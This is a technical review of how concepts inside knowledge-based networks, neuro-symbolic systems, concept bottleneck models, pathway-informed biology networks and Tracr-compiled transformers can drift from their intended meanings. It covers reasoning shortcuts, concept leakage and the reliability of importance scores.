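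In one run on 80 promoter examples, EITHER, the program that edits rules directly, could not loosen the strict minus-10 patterns in small steps, so it discarded them. Its revised theory therefore treats the minus-10 region as present in every sequence. It did the same with the conformation rules. It then tried to recover the lost information by adding rules under the heading "minus-35". Four of the six resulting rules include a letter from outside that region, at −12, −44, −47 or −50. The T at −12 had come from the minus-10 rules and the A at −44 from the conformation rules.

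Since the other two conditions always hold, the revised theory classifies a sequence as a promoter exactly when "minus-35" is true, so the name of one binding region now means the same as "promoter". EITHER contains no neural network, so this kind of shift doesn't depend on hidden units or backpropagation. It can happen whenever a program corrects a theory to fit final answers and has no suitable way to express the correction where it belongs.

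A richer rule language can help keep concepts in place. NEITHER-MofN, a descendant of EITHER, can change "all of these conditions" to "at least M of them". In Donoho and Rendell's example, it kept separate definitions for the two binding regions and needed nine M-of-N rules, where ordinary logic would have needed thirty. But one of its minus-10 rules still includes a G at −34, which belongs to the minus-35 region. In the rules extracted from KBANN's promoter network, none of the minus-10 rules used a position from outside that region. With one published example from each system, this is only a hint that finer adjustments keep concepts in place better.

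Donoho and Rendell credit much of KBANN's success to its more flexible language, in which a rule can accept partial matches and weight some conditions more than others. But they consider a fundamental reorganisation of the theory unlikely, because training makes a series of small changes to the original network. Opitz and Shavlik cite their paper in support of using neural networks, but also present REGENT's genetic search as a way to reorganise the theory further. Both positions fit the building example, where B's weights can express many partial matches but can't supply a second concept.

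Donoho and Rendell's own system keeps the concepts unchanged and learns new ways to combine them. It turns each part of the theory into a score between −1 and 1. A true condition scores 1 and a false one −1. A conjunction gets the average of its conditions' scores, and a disjunction gets the highest. A sequence that matches five of the six letters in TATAAT therefore scores 0.67 on that pattern. A standard learning program then builds a decision tree from the scores. Donoho and Rendell report better results than earlier systems on three problems.

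For the building, such a tree could first test whether the score for "employee" is 1 and, if it isn't, test for an invitation and an escort. This gives the right answer in all sixteen cases, and "employee" still means someone with a card and a code. However, the system they tested can't add or remove a concept's conditions. If the original theory had also wrongly required employees to wear a badge, the tree could accept a lower score, but the badge would stay in the definition.

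## When the rules fit but the learned concepts are wrong

Donoho and Rendell's system kept its concepts fixed and learned new ways to combine them. Many later systems that join neural networks to written rules instead keep the rules fixed and learn the concepts. A network identifies concepts in raw data, such as the digits in two handwritten images, and the rules are used to compute the answer from them. The rules may be as secure as the definition of addition and need no refinement. But the training examples are usually labeled only with the answers, as they were for promoters, so the network can interpret the images in any way that produces the right answer under the rules.

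DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, shows where the freedom comes from. Its network assigns a probability to every combination of concepts c that the input x might contain. The probability of an answer y is the total for all the combinations from which the rules derive y:

p(y | x) = sum of p(c | x) over every c that gives y

Training raises this total for the correct answer, whichever combination produces it. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that if the answer is a sum of 10, nine pairs of digits work equally well, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1.

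*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a mapping from inputs to concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. This excludes networks that are wrong only because they are undertrained. A network with a shortcut has already reached an optimum, so further training on the same data does not push it toward the true concepts.

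### Swapping 0 and 1

Suppose the same network reads two images, one at a time, and each shows a 0 or a 1. The rule is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) note in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* that a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every answer right. The table shows how this swap affects exclusive-or and addition.

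| Digits shown | Digits read | Correct exclusive-or | Exclusive-or after swap | Correct sum | Sum after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Exclusive-or has only four possible input pairs, so more data cannot expose the swap. The swap does harm only when someone uses the digits for another purpose, such as adding them.

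Addition rules out the swap if the training data covers all four pairs, because 0 + 0 would come out as 2 and 1 + 1 as 0. But if the data contains only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0, the swap still produces the right sums, and the network gives its first wrong answer when the two digits are equal. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give the same example with the digits 1 and 2, which can be swapped without violating the constraint if the only constraint is that they sum to 3.

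### Counting the solutions

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues turned this kind of check into a formula. Let g be the true concepts in an example, α(g) the concepts that the network reads, and β the answer that the rules derive from a set of concepts. A reading α fits the data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that pass, minus one for the correct reading. The formula assumes that the image always determines its true concepts and that, under the rules, those concepts lead to exactly one answer. It counts only readings that assign one set of concepts to each g.

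The number of shortcuts depends heavily on whether the network reads the images separately or together. If it applies one reader to each image separately, the only shortcut for exclusive-or is to swap 0 and 1. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, consider a network that reads both images together. It can report each pair as either of the two pairs with the same exclusive-or. With two options for each of four pairs, 2⁴ = 16 readings fit the data, and 15 of them are shortcuts. One of these reports "0, 0" for both equal pairs and "0, 1" for both unequal pairs, so it never tells the two digits apart.

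Under the same conditions, even addition over all four pairs has shortcuts. The sums 0 and 2 each fit only one pair, but (0, 1) and (1, 0) both sum to 1, so the network can output either pair for each of these two inputs. That gives four readings that fit the sums, of which one is correct and three are shortcuts.

More generally, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, that answer multiplies the number of readings that fit by M^M. Under the driving rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", three of the four combinations lead to "stop", so 3³ = 27 readings fit, including one that labels every pedestrian as a red light. If the answer were instead twice the first concept plus the second, the four combinations would give 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only the correct reading would fit.

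The formula also shows that the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations present in the training data, the readings that the network's architecture allows, and what the training objective rewards besides correct answers.

Bortolotti and colleagues built countrss, a program that runs before training and counts the readings of the input that fit the rule and the training data. They tried it on two rules for three binary digits, allowing the network to mix up the order of the digits and to misread each one. With complete training data, 6 readings fit the rule that all three digits must be 1, and 24 fit three-digit exclusive-or, including the correct reading in each case. The 6 are the possible orders of the digits. Exclusive-or allows four times as many because flipping any two digits leaves the answer unchanged. With a single training example, the count for exclusive-or rises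 to 192.

Counting shortcuts becomes hard for larger problems. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They also prove that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is generally thought to be harder still. For complex tasks, countrss therefore approximates the count.

### When the answers do determine the concepts

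If the count is zero, any system that fits the answers perfectly must have the correct concepts, given unlimited data, according to a theorem by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues. This includes systems that spread their probability over several readings, provided that spreading it over combinations with different answers makes the system less sure of its answer. DeepProbLog meets this condition. If it splits its probability equally between "0, 1" and "0, 2", it gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of one half each, which makes it less accurate.

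In 2023, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proposed a simpler test for networks that read each image separately. It compares inputs that repeat a single concept, such as "0, 0" and "1, 1". The rules pass if all such inputs lead to different answers. Addition passes because the sums are 0 and 2, while exclusive-or fails because both answers are 0.

The test works because a reader that mistakes one digit for another will sometimes make the same mistake on both images of a pair. If it misreads a 0 as a 1 in a tenth of cases, it misreads both images of "0, 0" in about a hundredth and gets the sum wrong. The theorem therefore limits the concept error to roughly the square root of the answer error for two images, and the kth root for k images. An answer error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of around 10%, up to a constant factor. The reasoning also requires equal pairs in the data, and the training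 set with only 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 has none.

Takemura and colleagues prove that if only one reading fits the rules, no two labels can be swapped without breaking a rule. The reverse doesn't hold, so checking for swaps isn't enough to show that only one reading fits. Their counterexample has three concepts, 0, 1 and 2, and rules that require 1 to follow 0, 2 to follow 1, and 0 to follow 2. Swapping any two labels breaks a rule, but changing 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0 all at once breaks none.

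Their analysis mostly assumes that different digits receive different labels, but a trained network may give two digits the same label. MNIST-Half, a standard test, trains on four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If the five digits must have distinct labels from 0 to 4, only the correct labels fit. If labels can repeat, a network can also read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests networks on versions of this task with extra sums, starting with 0 + 2 = 2. In principle, that one extra sum is enough to rule out the wrong labels for a network that reads the digits separately. Since 0 + 0 = 0 already fixes the label for 0, the new sum fixes the label for 2, and the other sums then fix 3 and 4.

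### Answer scores beside concept scores

Trained networks do learn these shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three systems on three-digit exclusive-or and on the addition of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. The systems were DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for concepts that contradict the answer, and Logic Tensor Networks, in which truth comes in degrees. The researchers kept only networks that fitted the answers almost perfectly, 30 for each system and task. All of the exclusive-or networks had learned shortcuts, even though they received the true digits as input and could have copied them. For addition, the share was between 83% and 100%. When the researchers made the networks handle each digit separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks.

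Reading the digits separately no longer helps if the training data is too narrow. In a version of digit addition called MNIST-EvenOdd, the networks train on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. A network can then mistake even digits for odd ones, and vice versa, and still get the sums right, because pairs such as 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 have the same sum. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a network's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

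| Task | System | Answers | Concepts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd digit pairs | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | Marconato, Vergari and colleagues |
| Even or odd digit pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | Marconato, Vergari and colleagues |
| Even or odd digit pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | Marconato, Vergari and colleagues |
| Even or odd digit pairs | DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
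| Real driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 | Marconato, Vergari and colleagues |
| Synthetic driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | Bortolotti and colleagues |
| Synthetic driving scenes | Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | Bortolotti and colleagues |

Guessing among ten digits would give a concept score of about 10, so scores close to zero mean that the networks had learned to tell digits apart but consistently gave them the wrong names. In principle, very little information about the concepts is needed to prevent this. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, one labelled image per digit shows what each concept looks like, which distinguishes between interpretations that fit the answers equally well.

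The driving results need more caution. The real scenes are dashboard-camera images from BDD-OIA, and the network has to decide which of four actions are safe. The rules connect these actions to 21 concepts, such as red lights and pedestrians. The network's concept score was 39.4, but the images are hard to read, some of the concept labels are unreliable, and even a network that learned the concepts directly from the labels reached only 60.3. Shortcuts could therefore explain the gap of about 21 points between the two networks, but not the rest of the shortfall. Many combinations of concepts certainly fit the same answers. On a reduced version of the task with six concepts, *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) finds that a single yes-or-no answer barely constrains the concepts.

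Wrong concepts matter most when the rules change. For example, an ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency, so a system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would drive on when somebody is in the road. When Bortolotti and colleagues tested the systems on synthetic scenes with such a rule, DeepProbLog's answer score fell from 80 to 62. Logic Tensor Networks had a slightly lower concept score, but their answer score fell less, from 82 to 72. So the average concept score is at best a rough guide to how well a system will handle new rules. It probably matters more which concepts are wrong and whether the new rules use them.

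### Concept scores that carry extra information

Even when every concept is labeled, as in concept bottleneck models, the learned concepts can differ from the intended ones. These models predict named concepts from the input and then compute the answer from those predictions, usually with a simple learned layer. Because the predictions are graded scores and the labels are only yes or no, the exact score can carry information that the label doesn't.

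Suppose a model has to tell tigers from zebras, and one of its concepts is "striped". It gives tigers a score of 0.95 and zebras 0.75. Both animals are striped and both scores are above 0.5, so the concept predictions are all correct. Knowing that an animal is striped doesn't help tell the two apart, but the answer layer can still separate them perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.85, which is an example of concept leakage.

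*CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it, for each concept, as

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted score, c is the true concept and y is the answer. I is the information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. With equal numbers of tigers and zebras, H(y) is 1 bit. The score gives the full 1 bit of information about the answer and the true concept gives none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum, even though the concept accuracy is 100%.

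Leakage also defeats one of the main purposes of these models, letting a person correct a concept to get a better answer. If a user sees that the model gave a zebra a score of 0.75 for "striped" and corrects it to 1, the model will answer "tiger".

The literature traces the problem to two papers from 2021, by Mahinpei and colleagues and by Margeloiu and colleagues. In one early kind of demonstration, researchers restricted a model to concepts known to be irrelevant to the answer and measured its accuracy. The true values of these concepts would allow only guessing, so any accuracy above chance had to come from leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this idea by adding concepts in order of relevance and comparing, at each step, a classifier that uses the predicted concepts with one that uses the true ones. Its example of leakage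 is a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helped it recognise a person as male.

Measured leakage varies a good deal with the model's design. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept as a list of numbers, and 0.108 for a probabilistic version, from one training run each. An energy-based model scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score can mean that the concepts play little part in the answer.

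In a different test, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scrambles the concept information. If a model's answers depend on what its concepts mean, scrambling should reduce its accuracy to chance. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but an existing model that computes its answers from continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

There is still no settled way to measure leakage. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested an information-based measure, mainly on artificial data where they controlled the leakage, and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate the information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead defines leakage as any accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. That limit is easy to work out for tigers and zebras, where it is 50%, but harder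 to establish on real data.

The "hard" models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) round every score to 0 or 1 before computing the answer. Rounding would stop the leak in this example, but the model would then have to guess between tigers and zebras. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a model to its concepts can substantially reduce its accuracy. As with the "employee" unit in the building example, the cause is a missing concept. The model has no concept that separates tigers from zebras, so the "striped" score encodes that difference as well as whether the animal has stripes.

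### What changes when the rules can change too

All these systems can mislabel a concept, but they differ from a knowledge-based network in what training can adjust.

| System | Concepts | Rules from concepts to answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based network | Start in place, can change | Start in place, can change |
| Neuro-symbolic system with fixed rules | Learned from answers | Fixed |
| Concept bottleneck model | Learned from concept labels | Learned |

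Fixed rules limit which wrong concepts a network can learn while still giving correct answers. Swapping 0 and 1 produces wrong sums only because the rule for adding stays the same. In a knowledge-based network, training could reverse a hidden unit's meaning and adjust the later weights to compensate, as Towell and colleagues did by hand, without changing any answer. A task that has no shortcuts under fixed rules can therefore have some when the rules are adjustable, so the guarantees for fixed rules don't carry over. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) extends the theory to systems that learn both the concepts and the rules. It gives conditions under which the answers determine both, but finds that these conditions often aren't met in practice.

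A knowledge-based network does have a much better starting point. Its minus-10 unit begins as a detector of published minus-10 patterns, whereas a digit reader with random weights starts with no bias toward the correct names over swapped ones. But the counting formula doesn't include the starting weights. They can affect which solution training reaches, but they don't eliminate the other solutions that fit the data.

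Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, shows how much the solutions that networks learn can differ from those that are possible. Xu trained networks on digit arithmetic, ten times for each task, and looked for cases in which a network misread the digits but still got the right answer. In all 94 cases, the answer was a product of zero. If one digit is 0, the network can misread the other without changing the product. These misreadings were about 50% more common than they would have been if the errors were independent, so training had added to them. The rules and the architecture also allowed alternative readings for twelve other answers, but the networks never produced one. A large number of possible shortcuts is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't predict how often a network will learn them.

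How much a good start protects a network depends on whether the starting solution already fits the data. A digit reader that starts with the correct names makes no errors on exclusive-or, so training has nothing to correct, but the same is true of a reader that starts with the names swapped. A knowledge-based network needs refinement because its starting rules get answers wrong, as the promoter rules did, so training has to change it. Training on the answers alone cannot ensure that the change improves its definition of the minus-10 region.

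## Later networks built from pathway maps and from programs

Since about 2018, biologists have built many networks whose hidden units are named after genes, proteins or pathways. Like the promoter network, they learn only from correct final answers. But unlike Towell and Shavlik, their designers usually take only the wiring from existing knowledge and start the weights at random. In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) reviewed 86 papers on these "visible" networks and found no standard terminology, tools or benchmarks.

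Ma and colleagues introduced DCell in 2018 to predict how fast mutant yeast cells grow. *Biology-informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (2026) reports that many in the field regard DCell as the field's founding work. They built 2,527 subsystems of the cell into its layers and trained it on millions of yeast genotypes, according to *Technologies for whole-cell modeling*.

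P-NET, which Elmarakeby and colleagues presented in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (2021), predicts whether a prostate cancer has spread. It has units for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, arranged in six layers, and learned from data on about a thousand patients. Each gene's unit has three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, has extra copies or has lost copies. *The Rise of Hypothesis-Driven Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* describes links from each gene to the pathways that contain it, and from there to broader biological processes and the final prediction.

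Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, took the wiring of their networks from databases that record which proteins regulate which genes. Their main example predicts whether a T cell, a kind of immune cell, has received a signal through its receptor. In the cell, the signal travels from the receptor through signalling proteins to transcription factors, which change the activity of genes. The network runs in the opposite direction, from genes through transcription factors and signalling proteins to the receptor, because gene activity is what the experimenters can measure.

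### What the wiring settles

A network's wiring limits what its units can come to represent. In P-NET, the unit for the gene AR receives no input from other genes, so it cannot become a detector of something else in the tumour. KBANN's wiring did not prevent this kind of change, because it linked every minus-10 pattern to all 57 positions in the DNA.

The limit becomes looser higher up. If a pathway contains three genes, its unit might respond when any of them is mutated, only when all are, or only to the first gene. With random starting weights, the unit might also have a high value for a damaged pathway in one training run and a low value in the next, with later weights compensating. The wiring permits all of these. A name like "DNA repair" therefore shows which genes can affect the unit, but not what the unit detects. Similarly, "E/I[-10..10]" showed which DNA letters could affect an added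 unit in the splice-junction network.

Such a unit starts with no concept, so its meaning can't shift. The question is whether training gives it the meaning its name suggests.

### From importance to biology

Developers usually interpret the trained network by ranking its hidden units by importance. Fortelny and Bock calculate a weight for each node from the weights of its links. P-NET uses DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and calculates how much the difference contributes to the output. If a pathway's unit scores highly, researchers consider that the pathway may play a role in the disease and may test it in the laboratory.

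This reasoning relies on the unit's name to establish what the unit represents. An importance score describes only the unit's effect on the network's output, so even a perfectly accurate score would not show whether the unit's activation follows the pathway's activity.

Good predictions do not settle this either. Fortelny and Bock's T cell network reached a median AUC of 0.984, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary networks with the same number of nodes reached between 0.948 and 0.985, and the best of these had 151 times as many links. The biological wiring therefore did not reduce accuracy, but Fortelny and Bock found that the importance scores from standard training were hard to interpret.

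One reason is redundancy. In a small simulated network, two hidden nodes received equally useful information. Over repeated training runs, when one node received a high weight, the other tended to receive a low one, with a correlation of −0.79. A biologist who trained the network only once would have concluded that whichever node the random starting weights favoured was the more important.

Fortelny and Bock addressed this problem with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen nodes during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. The correlation between the two nodes' weights rose to 0.99. In the T cell network, switching off 10% of nodes raised the median correlation between repeated runs from 0.737 to 0.912, and the AUC barely changed. Dropout makes the scores more reproducible by spreading credit over all nodes that could serve the same function, so two redundant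 proteins will both get credit even if the cell uses only one.

### Retraining P-NET and scrambling its data

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, applied similar tests to P-NET. The published importance scores came from a network trained from one set of random starting weights. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained the network 50 more times, with different starting weights. All 50 networks predicted about as well as the original. Many nodes received similar scores, but a substantial number did not. In each of the last two layers, the node ranked first in the published network ranked second in the new ones.

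DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. The correlation between the scores of two DTox networks ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs of networks produced nearly opposite interpretations of the same data. Such checks were rare at the time. Among 25 models Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one had come with repeated training runs, and only DTox's developers had compared its interpretations with those from shuffled labels.

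In a second set of tests, Esser-Skala and Fortelny measured how much of a node's score comes from its position in the network. They made artificial data in which every gene was mutated and amplified in every metastatic sample and normal in every other sample. Each gene then predicted perfectly whether a sample was metastatic, so any difference between node scores had to come from the wiring. The differences were clear and nearly the same in all 51 networks they trained. With the real data, P-NET's top nodes scored well above this baseline, but many lower-ranked nodes did not.

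They then restored the real genetic data and randomly shuffled the labels marking which cancers had spread. The networks now did no better than chance on new patients, with an AUC close to 0.5. But their importance scores were about the same size as before and again consistent from run to run, and they had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from the real labels. The networks therefore reproduced part of the apparent finding about metastasis from labels that contained no information about it.

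Nodes tended to score highly when many other nodes fed into them, directly or through intermediate layers. P-NET already adjusts its scores for a node's immediate connections, but this doesn't remove the effect of longer paths. These results also show that retraining is a limited check, because even a perfectly reproducible score can be an artefact of the wiring.

To correct for this, Esser-Skala and Fortelny subtracted each node's average score under shuffled labels from its average score under the real ones. AR, the gene for the receptor that responds to male hormones, kept a strongly positive score, which fits its known role in prostate cancer. TP53, a famous cancer gene involved in many processes, received a negative score. This means only that its importance in the network was no greater than the wiring would lead one to expect, and TP53 may still be relevant to metastasis.

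Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on data from lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers. The correlation between the scores for any two cancers was between 0.55 and 0.83 before correction and between −0.02 and 0.47 after it. They conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. That is probably right, although different cancers may spread in some of the same ways. Subtracting a noisy baseline would also reduce the correlations, but averaging over 51 networks should have removed much of the noise.

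### Random wiring

If the pathway map matters, a network with scrambled wiring should do worse. The results conflict.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fortelny and Bock | T cell network with shuffled links | Real wiring generally predicted better |
| *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* | Inflammatory bowel disease, with genes linked to pathways at random | Real wiring no better |
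| *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* | Three experiments with a randomised biological graph | Real wiring better by 24% on average |
| *Sparsity is All You Need* | Several published models with random pathways | Real wiring never significantly better, and worse in three models |

*Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) makes the broadest comparison. It kept each model's sparsity and general structure, replaced the biological links with random ones, and ran each version 20 times. It also tried 30 different randomisations to check that the result didn't depend on a particular one. Random wiring did significantly better in three models (MPVNN, Deep-KEGG and PathDNN). If real pathways add nothing to accuracy, the benefit of these designs probably comes from having few links, which helps to prevent overfitting.

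An incomplete map may be part of the explanation. *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (2023) could match only a third of its genes to any pathway in the KEGG database. The success of the true graph in *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* (2024) shows that accurate links can help in some tasks, with moderate uncertainty in that result (95% confidence interval 11.4% to 40.1%). But even the randomised version of the graph beat several standard kinds of network. Towell and Shavlik found in 1994 that wiring without the starting weights gave their promoter networks no measurable benefit.

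Whether a unit's name is accurate is a separate question from how well the network predicts. If someone linked the unit named "DNA repair" to a random set of genes, the network might predict equally well, and the unit would still receive an importance score. If that score ranked near the top in a cancer study, readers would find it plausible.

Fortelny and Bock found something similar. Before they corrected for wiring effects, their shuffled networks ranked known regulators of T cell signalling about as highly as the real network did. After the correction, the real network was among the best, and the shuffled networks that matched it were notably similar to it. Agreement with textbook biology is thus weak evidence unless a shuffled network fails the same comparison. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* (2023) similarly objects that researchers often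 present the recovery of known relations as proof that a model is biologically plausible, although even untrained networks can produce explanations that look meaningful.

### The developers' own tests

P-NET's developers have since tested whether it can find signals they added to the data. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) randomly split real prostate cancer samples into two groups, then made mutations in one gene more common in one group. Whenever P-NET predicted the group better than chance, it ranked that gene first. This is good evidence that its top-ranked genes carry real signal, at least when a single gene has a strong effect.

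The simulations also showed that gene ranks meant little when predictions were close to chance. A frequently mutated gene could then rise in the ranking without any planted signal. P-NET also missed some signals that it was able to detect. In simulations with 10,000 samples, some genes differed between the groups only in how they varied together. P-NET recovered 80% of these genes when no simpler signal was present, but 60% when other genes differed strongly in their averages. A node with a low importance score may therefore represent something that matters in the disease but was not necessary for the network's predictions.

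Miller and colleagues also added inherited genetic variants to the tumour data. The predictions did not improve, but BRCA2, a gene with a known link to metastatic prostate cancer, rose from 388th to 78th among 4,854 genes. They take this as a sign that the extra data improved the interpretation. BRCA2 came first in one analysis that used only inherited variants, but P-NET predicted poorly from those variants and, judging by the simulations, its rankings are unreliable when it predicts poorly.

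The tests cover the ranking of genes. The gene units are next to the inputs, so they can represent little besides their genes. The names of the pathway units above them most need checking.

LEMBAS is a neural network that simulates signalling inside cells, and each of its links represents a known interaction between two molecules. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, its developers (Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues, 2026) added 100 false links at random and measured whether training weakened them. They trained 50 models for each combination of three data sets and three strengths of regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. With a strong enough penalty, the false links shrank more than the links from the biological database.

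The result is reassuring about incorrect entries in a pathway map, although LEMBAS cannot add a link that the map lacks. Nordenstorm and colleagues say that a model must pass this test to be trusted, but that passing is not enough. One reason is that networks with similar predictions can still assign different strengths to the interactions between molecules. When the researchers changed how they penalised weights, the accuracy of predictions changed little, but the distribution of the learned weights changed noticeably.

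None of these tests compares a pathway unit's activation with a measurement of the pathway in the same sample, and for most of the hidden concepts nobody has such measurements. In Fortelny and Bock's network, for example, the hidden nodes stand for protein activity, but the data records only gene activity. A protein can become active without any change in its gene, so Fortelny and Bock find it reassuring that their network identified regulators that other methods missed. For the same reason, however, their data cannot show whether the nodes match the activity of the proteins.

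### Programs compiled into transformers

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by building a network from a program whose every variable they can compute exactly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that does this for transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, or piece of text, in its input. Its layers read these numbers and add new ones. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP layers between them process each position separately.

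Tracr starts from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers. It lists every variable in the program, works out which values each can take, turns each step into an attention or MLP block, and arranges the blocks in order. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the list of numbers passed between layers.

One example program calculates, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP first writes a 1 wherever the letter is "x" and a 0 elsewhere, and an attention layer then averages these values over the letters so far. Of the compiled model's 14 dimensions, twelve hold the input, one holds the result of the test for "x", and one holds the share. The dimension for the test has an exact definition before any training begins, unlike a pathway unit with random weights.

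Lindner and colleagues then trained some compiled models to work with fewer dimensions. They froze the original weights and learned a single map that compressed the 14 dimensions into a smaller space and back. The training objective also penalised differences between the outputs of each original layer and its compressed counterpart. The model for counting "x" still worked with six dimensions. With eight, it mostly kept separate dimensions for the variables needed for the task and dropped the inputs for other letters.

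A second program, which sorts numbers, changed more. After compression it was almost always right, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. The original model used a separate dimension for each place a number could move to. The compressed one seems to have used a single dimension, with the size of the value giving the place. It still represented the same places, but anyone who relied on the compiler's labels to find them would have misread the model. This happened even though training could adjust little and explicitly rewarded preserving every layer.

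### Fine-tuning a compiled counter

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) compiled a model from a program that counts the letter "a" in a string, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to count "b" instead. As in KBANN, they first added small random numbers to the weights, here to keep training stable.

In some training sets, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount. A model could then get every answer right by counting a's as before and adding a constant. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper". The other training sets had this fixed gap in only some strings or in none. The table shows percent accuracy after training with the gap in all strings or in none. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

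| Learning rate | Training strings with the gap | Counts b, test strings with the gap | Counts b, test strings without it | Counts a, test strings without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | all | 100.0 | 0.7 | 35.8 |
| 0.01 | none | 96.3 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | all | 98.3 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.001 | none | 1.2 | 27.2 | 25.7 |
| 0.001 | all | 94.3 | 2.2 | 10.3 |
| 0.0001 | none | 0.0 | 28.7 | 10.6 |
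| 0.0001 | all | 98.3 | 0.2 | 10.6 |

When every training string had the gap, the models almost always gave the right number of b's on similar strings and almost never did on others, as one would expect if they were still counting a's. Their attention patterns support this explanation, since the models still attended to the a's and almost ignored the b's. Someone who saw only the training data and the answers might have wrongly relabelled the internal counter "number of b's".

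A pruning test showed that the models could still count a's, although the last column suggests they had mostly lost this ability. Jain and colleagues looked for the weights whose removal should most improve performance on the old task and set them to zero. Removing one weight could raise accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. They used the old task's correct answers to choose the weight, but deleting one number could hardly have taught the model to count, so the counting procedure must have survived, hidden by a small change. The pruned models also gave a range of different numbers, so the improvement did not come from repeating one common answer.

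This large recovery occurred only in models that had trained on strings with the gap. Models trained on strings without the gap had to learn something new. At a learning rate of 0.01, they learned to read from the b's while still reading from the a's, and a little further training at a rate of 0.0001 brought back the old ability. After fine-tuning at 0.1, the old ability did not come back, and Jain and colleagues conclude that such large steps had damaged the original mechanism.

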